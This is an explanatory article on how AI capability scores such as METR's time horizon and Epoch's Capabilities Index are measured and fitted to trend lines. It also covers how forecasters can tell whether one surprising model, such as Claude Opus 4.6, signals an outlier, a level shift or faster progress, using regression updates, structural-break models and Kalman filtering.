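# Telling trend continuation from regime change after one surprising AI model

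## How AI progress is measured and turned into a trend line

Researchers who track AI test each new model, combine the results into a single score, and plot the score against the model's release date. A line through the points gives an estimated rate of progress, and forecasters extend the line to guess what later models will be able to do. METR, a research non-profit, publishes one widely used series, the time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. The research group Epoch AI publishes another, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many existing tests.

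Occasionally a new model falls far from the trend line. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one case. In January 2026, the best model METR had measured was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated the new model's time horizon at about 12 hours. At the earlier pace of roughly one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would have grown from five hours to a little over six in that period.

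Whether one surprising model is enough reason for forecasters to draw a steeper trend line depends partly on how much of the gap between its result and the existing line could come from the measurement itself. That in turn depends on how researchers measure the points and fit the line.

### The time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The first version, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), had 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a financial simulation by rewriting its core for graphics chips takes eight hours.

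These task lengths come mostly from timing people. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. When a task has no valid human time, perhaps because too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians, reports that 29% of the current 228 tasks have no valid human time.

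Next the AI model attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study and six now. It works without human help, using tools that let it write and run code, and each attempt ends up as a pass or a fail. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR summarises the fall with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

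p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human expert. Each AI model has its own h, which sets where the curve sits along the scale of task lengths, and β, which sets how steeply it drops. METR picks the h and β that make the model's actual passes and fails most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

When t equals h, the formula gives p = 1/2. So h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the AI has a predicted 50% chance of success. The predicted chance is 80% at a shorter length, h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in their study, Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 1, which gives a predicted 20% chance of success on a four-hour task.

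A five-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours, not to how long the AI can work alone. The AI usually finishes such tasks much faster. The 50% is an average success rate across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the current scores, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

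### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Timing people is expensive, and a suite of a few hundred software tasks covers only part of what AI models do. Epoch AI instead uses existing scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) in many subjects. These scores are hard to compare over time because developers and testers rarely run an old model and a new one on the same benchmarks. A test that was hard in 2022 can't distinguish between the models of 2026, because they all score near 100%.

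Exam boards face a similar problem when pupils sit different papers, and their solution, item response theory, is what Epoch AI borrows. The idea is to estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together, from the overlaps. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the version for AI models. In the form that Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

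expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes: a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

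Epoch AI fits all the C, D and α values at once. C is the ECI, a latent score, meaning that nobody observes it directly. Each ECI comes with a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. An AI model gets an ECI only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling carry little information.

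The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but could have chosen any other two numbers without changing the index's predictions. A score of 155 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Slopes can also be compared, so if the index climbs twice as many points a year as before, progress on this scale has doubled in speed. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a 5-point gain corresponded, though only roughly, to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Old scores can shift slightly when Epoch AI refits the index with new results.

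The ECI can draw on far more tests than the time horizon can, but its unit has no intuitive meaning. METR and Epoch AI both score models without using their release dates. This is useful for tracking trends, because any steady rise over time comes from the data rather than from the scoring method.

### From scores to a trend line

An analyst plots each model's score against its release date. Time horizons are plotted on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same distance, so growth by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line. The ECI doesn't need a logarithmic scale because Epoch AI treats equal differences in score as equal gains.

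The usual way to draw the line is least squares. Among all straight lines y = a + bx, it is the one that minimises the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. Its slope has a simple formula:

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the dates and of the scores, and Σ means a sum over all the models. Take three invented models released a year apart, with time horizons of 1, 4 and 8 hours. In base-2 logarithms these are 0, 2 and 3, and the formula gives a slope of 1.5, that is, 1.5 doublings a year. The middle model sits a third of a doubling above the line and the other two sit a sixth of a doubling below it.

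A slope of b doublings a year is easier to read as a doubling time or a yearly growth factor. On the trend line, the time horizon doubles every 12/b months and grows by a factor of 2^b each year. In one real case, the slope is 1.72 doublings a year, which gives a doubling time of 12/1.72, or about seven months, and a yearly growth factor of 2^1.72, or about 3.3.

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up in 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

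Changes in doubling time that look small can shift a forecast by years. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 59 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings. That would take more than four years if each doubling took seven months, but only a little over two if each took 3.6 months.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

An analyst can be unsure about three separate things that a plot of scores against dates does not make obvious: a given model's score, how far models fall from the trend line, and the line's slope.

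METR estimates the error in a model's score by resampling: it draws many random versions of its task suite, recomputes the time horizon for each, and reports the range that holds 95% of the results. A January note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's writer, who also helped write the original paper, says they have no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Errors used to be about a factor of two in each direction, but they have grown as fewer tasks are hard enough for the best models to fail. METR now marks estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

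The resampling doesn't capture every source of error. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few odd failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve and stretching it to the right. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the same model's time horizon by 40%. The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length.

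For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old pace implied about six hours, which is just inside that interval. Measurement error alone could therefore have produced the surprise, but the interval is also consistent with a true value several times the headline figure.

**Scatter around the line.** Even with perfect measurement, some models would sit above the trend line and some below, because developers release them at irregular intervals, spend different amounts on training them, and aim them at different uses. More tasks and more runs would reduce the error in the scores but not these real differences. The usual measure of scatter is the typical vertical distance from the line, which for time horizons can be counted in doublings.

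The chart mixes measurement error with real differences between models, and an analyst cannot separate them by subtracting the published error bars, because much of the error is common to all models. If METR happened to pick unusually hard two-hour tasks, every model that could attempt them would score too low. Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors are highly correlated for this reason. Comparisons between models are therefore somewhat safer than the separate error bars suggest, although METR wrote in its January note that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

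Under the standard assumptions of least squares, the standard error of the slope is s / √Σ(x − x̄)², where s is the typical scatter around the line and x is each point's date. It shrinks when the points scatter less, when there are more of them, and when they span more time. A slope can therefore be known fairly precisely even when almost none of the individual points are. Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days, which corresponds to growth by a factor of 2.8 to 4.4 per year.

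An error shared by all the human times shifts the trend line without changing its slope. If every human time in the suite were ten times too long, every time horizon would also be ten times too long, and every point on the logarithmic chart would sit 3.3 doublings too high, but the slope would be the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant.

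Errors that grow with task length are more dangerous, because the longest tasks matter mainly for the newest models. Overestimating how long those tasks take people raises the recent end of the trend line but not the early end, which looks just like faster progress. METR acknowledges this risk in its January note, since most of the longer tasks have no human timings. ErnestScribbler raises a related worry that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, but could not test this without more data.

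The published interval of 171 to 249 days is also narrower than it might be, because Kwa and colleagues resampled task families, tasks and runs but always used the same set of AI models. The interval therefore leaves out the uncertainty from which models developers happened to build, which matters most when one new model arrives.

All of this assumes that a straight line is the right shape. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI models than 2-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Within the 2-to-30-minute range, a modest improvement in a model can produce several doublings in the length of tasks it can complete. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another statistical reanalysis, fitted four different trend shapes to the same results.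 All four fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

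## Outlier, one-time jump or faster growth: what one surprising model could mean

A model that scores far above the trend line may be an outlier, in which case later models will fall back to the old line. Its score may reflect a one-time jump that also raises later models' scores, or the start of faster progress. Or the trend may have been a curve all along. Any of these could produce the same score, but they lead to very different forecasts.

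### Four explanations as equations

In the equations below, y is a model's score, counted in doublings when the score is a time horizon, and t is the model's date. The old trend line is y = a + bt, where b is the rate of progress. T is the date when the trend changes, and I(…) equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Real scores would also scatter around whichever line or curve is right.

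An outlier is a single point off the trend that carries no information about later points:

y = a + bt + w·I(t = T)

The model at date T scores w above the line, and every other model is on the line. A lucky draw of test tasks or a peculiarity that the model's successors don't share could cause this.

After a level shift, progress continues at the old rate from a higher base:

y = a + bt + w·I(t ≥ T)

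The equals sign has become "equal or later", so every later model also gets the extra w.

A slope change is a lasting change in the rate itself:

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − T)

From T onwards, the score climbs at a rate of b + c instead of b, so its distance from the old line keeps growing. Because the score doesn't jump at T, a model can be well above the old line only if the rate changed some time before the model's date. A regime change is a slope change that persists over later models, so a level shift doesn't count as one, however large it is.

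Smooth curvature involves no break at all:

y = a + bt + qt², with q > 0

Here the rate of progress, b + 2qt, rises throughout. A straight line fitted to the early models rises too slowly to match the later ones, so eventually a new model looks surprising even though nothing unusual has happened.

Statisticians worked out the first three cases using economic and other data that arrive at regular intervals. Tsay (1988), in *Outliers, level shifts, and variance changes in time series*, warned that outliers and level shifts are common but that analysts often ignore them. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, treat the two as ends of a scale, set by the share of a jump that survives each step. A share of 0 gives an outlier, a share of 1 gives a level shift, and a share in between gives a temporary change. With the share of 0.7 that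 they recommend, a jump of one doubling would shrink to 0.7 of a doubling at the next step and about half a doubling at the one after.

In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) gives the clearest contrast between a level shift and a slope change. Perron treated the 1929 crash as a sudden change in the level of American economic series, and the slowdown after the 1973 oil shock as a change in the slope of output growth. In *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks*, Byrne and Perman (2006) give Perron's equations, which match the two above, and a third version in which level and slope change together. Estima, a maker of statistical software, calls the three versions "crash", "join" and "full break".

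### A worked example

In an invented series, a new model comes out every four months, and the time horizon has doubled each time. The trend line reaches two hours at the fifth model and predicts four hours for the sixth, but the sixth model's time horizon is eight hours, one doubling above the trend.

For the outlier and the level shift, w is one doubling. For the slope change, if the rate changed at the date of the fifth model, the time horizon has since doubled twice in four months, so the new pace is one doubling every two months. For smooth curvature, the quadratic curve that puts the sixth model one doubling above the least-squares line through the first five keeps those five within 0.3 of a doubling of the line. An analyst could easily mistake deviations that small for ordinary scatter.

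The table gives each model's distance above the old line in doublings, with its time horizon in brackets.

| Explanation | Surprising model | 4 months later | 8 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 1 (8 hours) | 0 (8 hours) | 0 (16 hours) | 0 (32 hours) |
| Level shift | 1 (8 hours) | 1 (16 hours) | 1 (32 hours) | 1 (64 hours) |
| Slope change | 1 (8 hours) | 2 (32 hours) | 3 (128 hours) | 4 (512 hours) |
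| Smooth curvature | 1 (8 hours) | 2 (32 hours) | 3.3 (156 hours) | 4.9 (927 hours) |

The surprising model fits every row equally well, so the probability of each explanation depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand. Chen and Liu derive the same result for their types of outlier. Their method distinguishes the types by the pattern of deviations from the date of the disturbance onwards, but when the disturbance occurs at the last observation, there is only one deviation. The estimated size of the disturbance is then the same for every type, which makes the type "impossible to empirically distinguish". According to IMSL's *Time Series Analysis and Forecasting*, the manual for a software library that includes their algorithm, the algorithm can't classify an outlier at the last observation. In another paper from the same year, on forecasting, Chen and Liu (1993) found that there may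 still be too little information to identify the type when the outlier is near the end of the series. They suggested that this could justify combining statistical forecasts with human judgement.

Four months later, the next model can begin to show which explanation is right. A seventh model at 8 hours would point to an outlier, one at 16 hours to a level shift, and one at 32 hours to faster growth. Scatter can make the result ambiguous, as a model at about 11 hours would be halfway between an outlier and a level shift. The values expected under those two explanations stay one doubling apart over time, so only more models can distinguish them. Faster growth becomes easier to recognise with time because its distance from the old trend line keeps growing.

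A smooth curve is much harder to tell from a change in slope. In the example, the two give the same result after four months and differ by less than a doubling after a year. In real data, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that on individual measures of progress, several upward-bending curves predicted later models about as well as two straight lines with different slopes.

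### Why later data may not settle it

Sometimes later data leave little doubt about whether a surprising point was an outlier or the start of a lasting change. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (Wendelberger, Gray and colleagues, 2021) shows satellite readings for a patch of forest in Myanmar. The filters for cloud and haze missed an odd reading in November 2017, and the readings after it returned to normal. In October 2019 the readings changed and did not return to normal, because the forest was gone.

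Road casualties in Britain were harder to classify. The number of car drivers killed or seriously injured fell sharply after a seat-belt law took effect in February 1983. Balke (1991), in *Detecting Level Shifts in Time Series*, ran two procedures on the monthly figures up to December 1984. Tsay's procedure classed the fall as a shock that would fade, while Balke's modified version found a permanent drop of about 18%. The results differed even with almost two years of monthly data after the law, far more points than an AI trend line gains in the same time.

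Balke traced the disagreement to how Tsay's procedure treats scatter. After a level shift, successive points fall on the same side of the old average. The procedure can misclassify this pattern as persistent scatter, in which one high value tends to be followed by another until the effect dies away. In simulations with a large level shift and strongly persistent scatter, it detected the shift in only 6% of samples and found a fading shock in 94%. Balke's alternative initially assumes no persistence. It detects more real level shifts but, used alone, also finds false ones.

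The economists' argument over Perron's result was about a similar question. Many economists believed that most economic series have a unit root, which means roughly that surprises have lasting effects and the series never returns to a fixed line. In such a series, every surprise acts partly like a level shift. Perron concluded that only the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock had lasting effects, and that other fluctuations faded. By Byrne and Perman's count, Perron's tests favoured a broken trend line for 10 of 13 series. In 1992, Zivot and Andrews estimated the break date from the data, and the number fell to three.

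### When the surprising model is weak

Suppose the sixth model has a time horizon of two hours, the same as the fifth, instead of the expected four. If it is an outlier, perhaps because a training run failed, the seventh model will reach eight hours on schedule. If developers have permanently lost one doubling, the seventh will reach four hours, the eighth will reach eight, and every later model will also be four months behind the original trend.

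A slope change has harsher consequences when the surprising model falls below the trend. The old trend gains one doubling every four months, so if the rate changed at the fifth model, a shortfall of one doubling means progress has stopped completely. A milder slowdown must have begun earlier. For instance, if the rate halved at the fourth model, the fifth should already have been half a doubling low.

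The curve also needs a different form, because an upside-down quadratic would eventually make time horizons shrink. Analysts who expect progress to flatten use S-shaped curves instead. In February, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted such curves to METR's data, one for the abilities of base models and one for reasoning, the ability to work through a problem before answering. By its estimate, base-model progress had started to slow just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and progress in reasoning would slow soon. Overall progress would then plateau unless there was another breakthrough as large as reasoning. METR's exponential trend, extended from the same data, implied ever larger gains.

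A bad result can even come just before faster growth. In *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Ben-David and Papell (1994) found that most of the countries they studied had grown steadily for decades until output suddenly dropped. These countries then grew at roughly double their earlier rate for many decades, even after output passed the level that the old path would have reached. An analyst who saw only the drop would have expected slower growth.

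### "Above trend", "acceleration" and "hitting a wall"

"Above trend" describes a model's position on one date. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) places Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview well above trend at writing code that exploits security flaws, roughly seven months ahead by one outside analysis. This lead is the model's vertical distance above the trend line divided by the line's slope, so in the worked example a model one doubling above the line is four months ahead. The next model's lead could be zero if this one was an outlier, four months again if there was a one-time jump, or eight months if growth has become faster.

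People use "acceleration" for all four cases. In the example, the time horizon goes from about two hours to eight in the four months between the fifth model and the sixth, roughly twice the usual pace. Anyone comparing only those two models would report an acceleration, even if the sixth was an outlier. The pace returns to normal at the next model after a level shift, rises once and stays up after a slope change, and keeps rising only with smooth curvature. The word can also cover a mixture of these. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models.

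"Hitting a wall" is just as vague. It suggests a ceiling, but people may say it after one failed training run, a one-time downward shift in the trend, or a lasting slowdown that still leaves room for much more progress.

### What each explanation does to a forecast

On the old line in the example, the time horizon reaches 64 hours after 16 months, counting from the surprising model, and 1,024 hours, about six working months, after 32 months. A level shift of one doubling brings the date for any target forward by w/b, or four months, so the time horizon reaches these two targets after 12 and 28 months.

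With the slope change, the time horizon reaches the two targets after 6 and 14 months, which saves 10 months on the nearer target and 18 on the further one. The general formula for the saving is

D·c / (b(b + c))

where D is the number of doublings between the break and the target. The saving grows in proportion to D, so a mistake about which explanation is right matters most for distant milestones. An outlier doesn't move any later date. It does, however, mean that one model with an eight-hour time horizon exists four months early, which matters to anyone worried about what such a model could do.

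A smoothly curving trend can shift distant dates even more. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the 95% interval for reaching a time horizon of 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033 on a straight line, and from July 2028 to March 2032 on a quadratic curve. In its January note, METR accepts that time horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially, because artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, but adds that there is little data on how strong the effect will be.

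The AI Futures timelines model, a published forecast, has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* points out that changing this setting from 0.92 to 1, which removes the curvature, moves the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045. Such a small change matters because it can determine whether the time horizon becomes infinite within a finite time. If one doubling took four months and each later doubling took 8% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 4/0.08 = 50 months, whereas if every doubling took four months, the time horizon would always stay finite.

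A faster rate may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's early-2026 update, argues that growth rose from about threefold per year before 2024 to about tenfold per year, and will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. The reason it gives is that developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and can't keep doing so once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. A temporary speed-up has the same lasting effect as a level shift. If the pace in the worked example doubled for one year and then returned to normal, the time horizon would stay three doublings above the old line, and every later milestone would arrive 12 months early.

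## How one new point moves a fitted line

A forecaster can add a surprising score to the chart and refit the line without knowing what caused it. With ordinary least squares, the change in slope depends on the size of the surprise, the new model's date, the number of earlier models, and how spread out their dates are.

### The update formula

Suppose the existing line rests on n models. Their average date is x̄, and S = Σ(x − x̄)² is the sum of their squared distances from it. A new model at date x₀ scores e above the line's prediction. Refitting the line with the new model included changes the slope by

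change in slope = e × [(x₀ − x̄) / S] / (1 + h)

where h = 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / S.

This follows from the ordinary formula for a least-squares slope. If we measure every score as a distance from the old line, the earlier models' distances cancel out, because the old line was the best fit to them, and only the new model contributes to the top of the formula. It contributes e times its distance from the new average date. That distance is n/(n + 1) × (x₀ − x̄), because adding the new model moves the average date slightly towards it. The bottom of the formula grows from S to S + n/(n + 1) × (x₀ − x̄)². Dividing the top by the bottom and simplifying gives the result above. Riddell (1975), in *Recursive Estimation Algorithms for Economic Research*, traces updates of this kind back to Carl Gauss and notes that the correction is always proportional to the prediction error.

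So a surprise of two doublings moves the slope twice as far as a surprise of one. The factor x₀ − x̄ appears because a new point changes the slope only if its date differs from the average. A surprising model at the average date would raise the whole line without tilting it, but the newest model is at the far end of the date range, so it also changes the slope. The larger S is, the less the new model changes the slope fitted to the earlier ones. S also appears in the slope's standard error.

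The leverage term h is the variance of the old line's estimate at the new date, divided by the variance of a single score around the true trend. In the sum 1 + h, the 1 represents the scatter of a single score and the h represents uncertainty in the line. Either can produce a surprise, and a least-squares fit treats a share h/(1 + h) of the surprise as error in the line.

### The same surprise with ten earlier models and with four

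An invented series has one model a quarter for ten quarters and a slope of 0.75 doublings a quarter, so its doubling time is 3/0.75 = 4 months. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives about the same doubling time for a straight-line fit to METR's results. The eleventh model lands one doubling above the line. The table gives the new slope, first using all ten earlier models and then using only the last four, whose slope is also 0.75.

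| Step | Ten earlier models | Last four only |
|---|---|---|
| Average date x̄ (quarter number) | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Distance of the new model, x₀ − x̄ | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum of squared distances, S | 82.5 | 5 |
| Leverage term, h | 1/10 + 30.25/82.5 = 0.467 | 1/4 + 6.25/5 = 1.5 |
| Change in slope | (5.5/82.5)/1.467 = 0.045 | (2.5/5)/2.5 = 0.2 |
| New slope (doublings a quarter) | 0.795 | 0.95 |
| New doubling time | 3/0.795 = 3.8 months | 3/0.95 = 3.2 months |

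A direct refit confirms both results. With eleven models, the average date is 6 and the squared distances from it sum to 110, so raising the last model by one doubling adds (11 − 6)/110 = 0.045 to the slope. With five models, the same calculation gives 2/10 = 0.2.

A single new model would move the ten-model line to a three-month doubling time only if it landed 5.5 doublings above the prediction, at about 45 times the expected time horizon. With four earlier models, 1.25 doublings would be enough. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one data point has a minimal effect on the best-guess trend, given the uncertainties, which is a fair description of a line fitted to ten models but not of one fitted to four.

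The two forecasts differ more than the two doubling times do, because refitting also raises the end of the line. At the eleventh model's date, the refitted line is 0.32 doublings higher than the old one if the fit includes ten earlier models, and 0.6 higher if it includes four. A year later, the difference is 0.5 doublings with ten earlier models and 1.4 with four, so with the shorter history, a surprise of one doubling raises the forecast for that date by more than one doubling.

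The slope fitted to the short history was also much less certain before the surprise. If models typically scatter around the line by half a doubling, the standard error of the old slope is 0.5/√82.5 = 0.055 with ten models and 0.5/√5 = 0.22 with four. In both cases the surprise moves the slope by less than one standard error. The drop from 4 months to 3.2 looks large mainly because four models were too few to estimate the rate precisely. A forecaster who picks the window after seeing the surprise can pick the one that shows the larger change.

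There can be good reasons to fit a short history. Pollock, in *Recursive Regression Estimation*, explains that each new error has less effect as data accumulate, which is right only if the underlying rate is constant. For processes liable to sudden changes, Pollock suggests a rolling regression, which drops the oldest point when a new one arrives. In the example, if the earlier models lie exactly on the line, a rolling fit to the latest four models would give a new slope of 1.05 and a doubling time of 2.9 months. For gradual changes, Pollock suggests reducing the weight of data as they age. If the weight of all older data falls by 30% each quarter, the effect of a one-doubling surprise on the slope settles at 0.09, and the doubling time falls to about 3.6 months.

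### When the new score is uncertain

So far every score has counted equally. If the newest score is less reliable than the others, weighted least squares gives it less influence by multiplying each squared gap by the score's precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Riddell gives the matching update. When the earlier scores are all equally reliable, it comes to

change in slope = e × [(x₀ − x̄) / S] / (r + h)

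where r is the variance of the new score divided by the variance of an earlier one. The 1 in the first formula was the special case in which the two are equal.

Suppose METR's 95% interval for the eleventh model runs from half the headline time horizon to twice it. That is one doubling either way, so the standard error is about half a doubling. Suppose also that real differences between models scatter them around the line with a standard deviation of half a doubling, and that the earlier scores contain almost no measurement error. Each earlier score then has a variance of 0.5² = 0.25. The new score has 0.25 from real differences plus 0.25 from measurement error, for a total of 0.5, so r = 2.

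With ten earlier models, the slope now rises by 0.0667/2.467 = 0.027, to 0.777, and the doubling time falls only to about 3.9 months. With four earlier models, the slope rises by 0.5/3.5 = 0.143, to 0.893, and the doubling time is 3.4 months instead of 3.2. If "one doubling either way" is the standard error rather than the 95% interval, r is 5 and the doubling times are 3.9 months with ten earlier models and 3.6 months with four. Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval covers more than a factor of ten, would get less weight than a model whose interval is one doubling either way.

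The new score's reliability matters only relative to that of the earlier scores. If all the earlier scores were as uncertain as the new one, r would go back to 1 and the doubling time to 3.8 months. Published intervals can also overstate the difference in reliability, because errors that all the models share largely cancel when a forecaster compares the new model with the line. METR resamples its tasks independently for each model, so a forecaster can't tell from the separate intervals how much error the models share. Riddell gives a general formula for correlated errors, but it requires the size of every correlation, which Riddell notes economists usually don't know either.

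Precision weighting doesn't correct for bias. In March 2026, METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons more than those of earlier models. The fix lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Noise in the human task times may be a larger problem. METR roughly estimates that correcting for it would lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. A 30% cut would remove half of a one-doubling surprise. A forecaster should subtract a known bias of this kind from e before deciding how much weight to give the remainder.

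### Letting the level and the slope drift

A single straight line assumes that the rate of progress never changes. The local linear trend model drops this assumption and lets both the level and the rate change a little at every step:

level = previous level + previous rate + random change in level

rate = previous rate + random change in rate

score = level + scatter

The manual for the *SSM Procedure* in SAS, a commercial statistics package, describes two settings for the model, one for how much the level varies and one for how much the slope varies. If both are zero, the model is the ordinary straight line.

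The Kalman filter, an algorithm from the 1960s that engineers use to track moving objects, estimates the level and the rate one observation at a time. It adds the old rate to the old level to predict the next score, compares the prediction with the actual score, and splits the surprise between the two estimates. *FIBER* (2026), a paper on training neural networks, writes the correction in its simplest form:

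new level = predicted level + α × surprise

new rate = old rate + β × surprise

The two numbers α and β are the Kalman gain. An α of 0.6 adds 60% of the surprise to the estimated level. The gain depends on the drift and scatter the analyst assumed and on how much data has already arrived, but not on the size of the surprise.

With no drift, the Kalman filter gives the same answer as least squares. Lawton, Jesionowski and Zarchan give the slope gain for evenly spaced data as 6/((k + 1)(k + 2)), where k is the number of earlier points, in *Comparison of Four Filtering Options for a Radar Tracking Problem*. Ten earlier points give a gain of 6/132 = 0.045, and four give 6/30 = 0.2, as before. The gain shrinks roughly with the square of the number of points, so with twenty earlier models it is only 0.013.

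With drift, the gains stop shrinking, because old models say less and less about the current rate. They settle at values that depend on λ, the typical random change in the rate per step divided by the typical scatter of a score. The settled slope gain is

β = ¼ (λ² + 4λ − λ√(λ² + 8λ))

The next table applies the settled gains to the one-doubling surprise, again with a scatter of half a doubling. In Lawton and colleagues' version, the level drifts only because the rate does. The first row is the least-squares fit to ten models, and the gains in the other rows are close to their settled values after ten models.

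| Typical change in the rate each quarter | α (level) | β (slope) | New doubling time | Rise in the forecast for a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.045 | 3.8 months | 0.5 doublings |
| 0.05 doublings a quarter (λ = 0.1) | 0.36 | 0.08 | 3.6 months | 0.7 doublings |
| 0.17 doublings a quarter (λ = 1/3) | 0.56 | 0.22 | 3.1 months | 1.4 doublings |
| 0.5 doublings a quarter (λ = 1) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.4 months | 2.8 doublings |

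All four rows use the same eleven scores. Depending on the assumed drift, the surprising model's effect ranges from almost nothing to a 40% cut in the doubling time. The ten earlier models provide too little information to choose confidently between nearby rows.

The estimated rate also depends on which part of the trend drifts. If the rate is fixed, the scores are exact, and every surprise is a permanent change in level, like the level shifts described earlier, then the best estimate of the rate is the average gain per quarter. The new point raises that average from 0.75 to 0.85, for a doubling time of 3.5 months.

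Assuming a lot of drift lets the estimate respond quickly to a real change but also makes it unstable. With the largest drift in the table, the estimated doubling time falls from 4 months to 2.4 after the surprising model. If the twelfth model is back on the old line, the estimate jumps to 4.8 months, longer than it was before the surprise. In the same case, the least-squares estimate goes to 3.8 months after the surprising model and stays there after the twelfth.

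Lawton and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated a radar following a ballistic missile. In the simplest filter, which uses fixed gains, a high drift setting reduced errors quickly but left them larger in the long run. The lowest setting took nearly the whole flight to become as accurate as the full Kalman filter. They describe the drift as a parameter for tuning the filter. Engineers can tune it on many simulated flights, but AI forecasters have only one history to tune it on.

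Past doubling times give a rough guide to the drift setting. Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of seven months in March 2025, or 0.43 doublings a quarter. Kinniment and colleagues reported 3.6 months in November 2026, or 0.83 doublings a quarter. Random changes of about 0.15 a quarter, close to the third row of the table, would typically add up to that difference over seven quarters. But the earlier figure was an average over six years. If the rate changed only once, in 2024, no single drift setting describes it well, because the right gain would have been high for a few models around the change and low for all the others.

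### Leave-one-out checks

A forecaster can also check how much a conclusion depends on one model by deleting that model and refitting the line. SAS's *Leave-one-out statistics and a formula to update a matrix inverse* (2019) describes a class of measures that do this for each observation in turn. In the worked example, leaving out the eleventh model changes the doubling time from 3.8 months back to 4 months. With the short history, it changes from 3.2 months back to 4.

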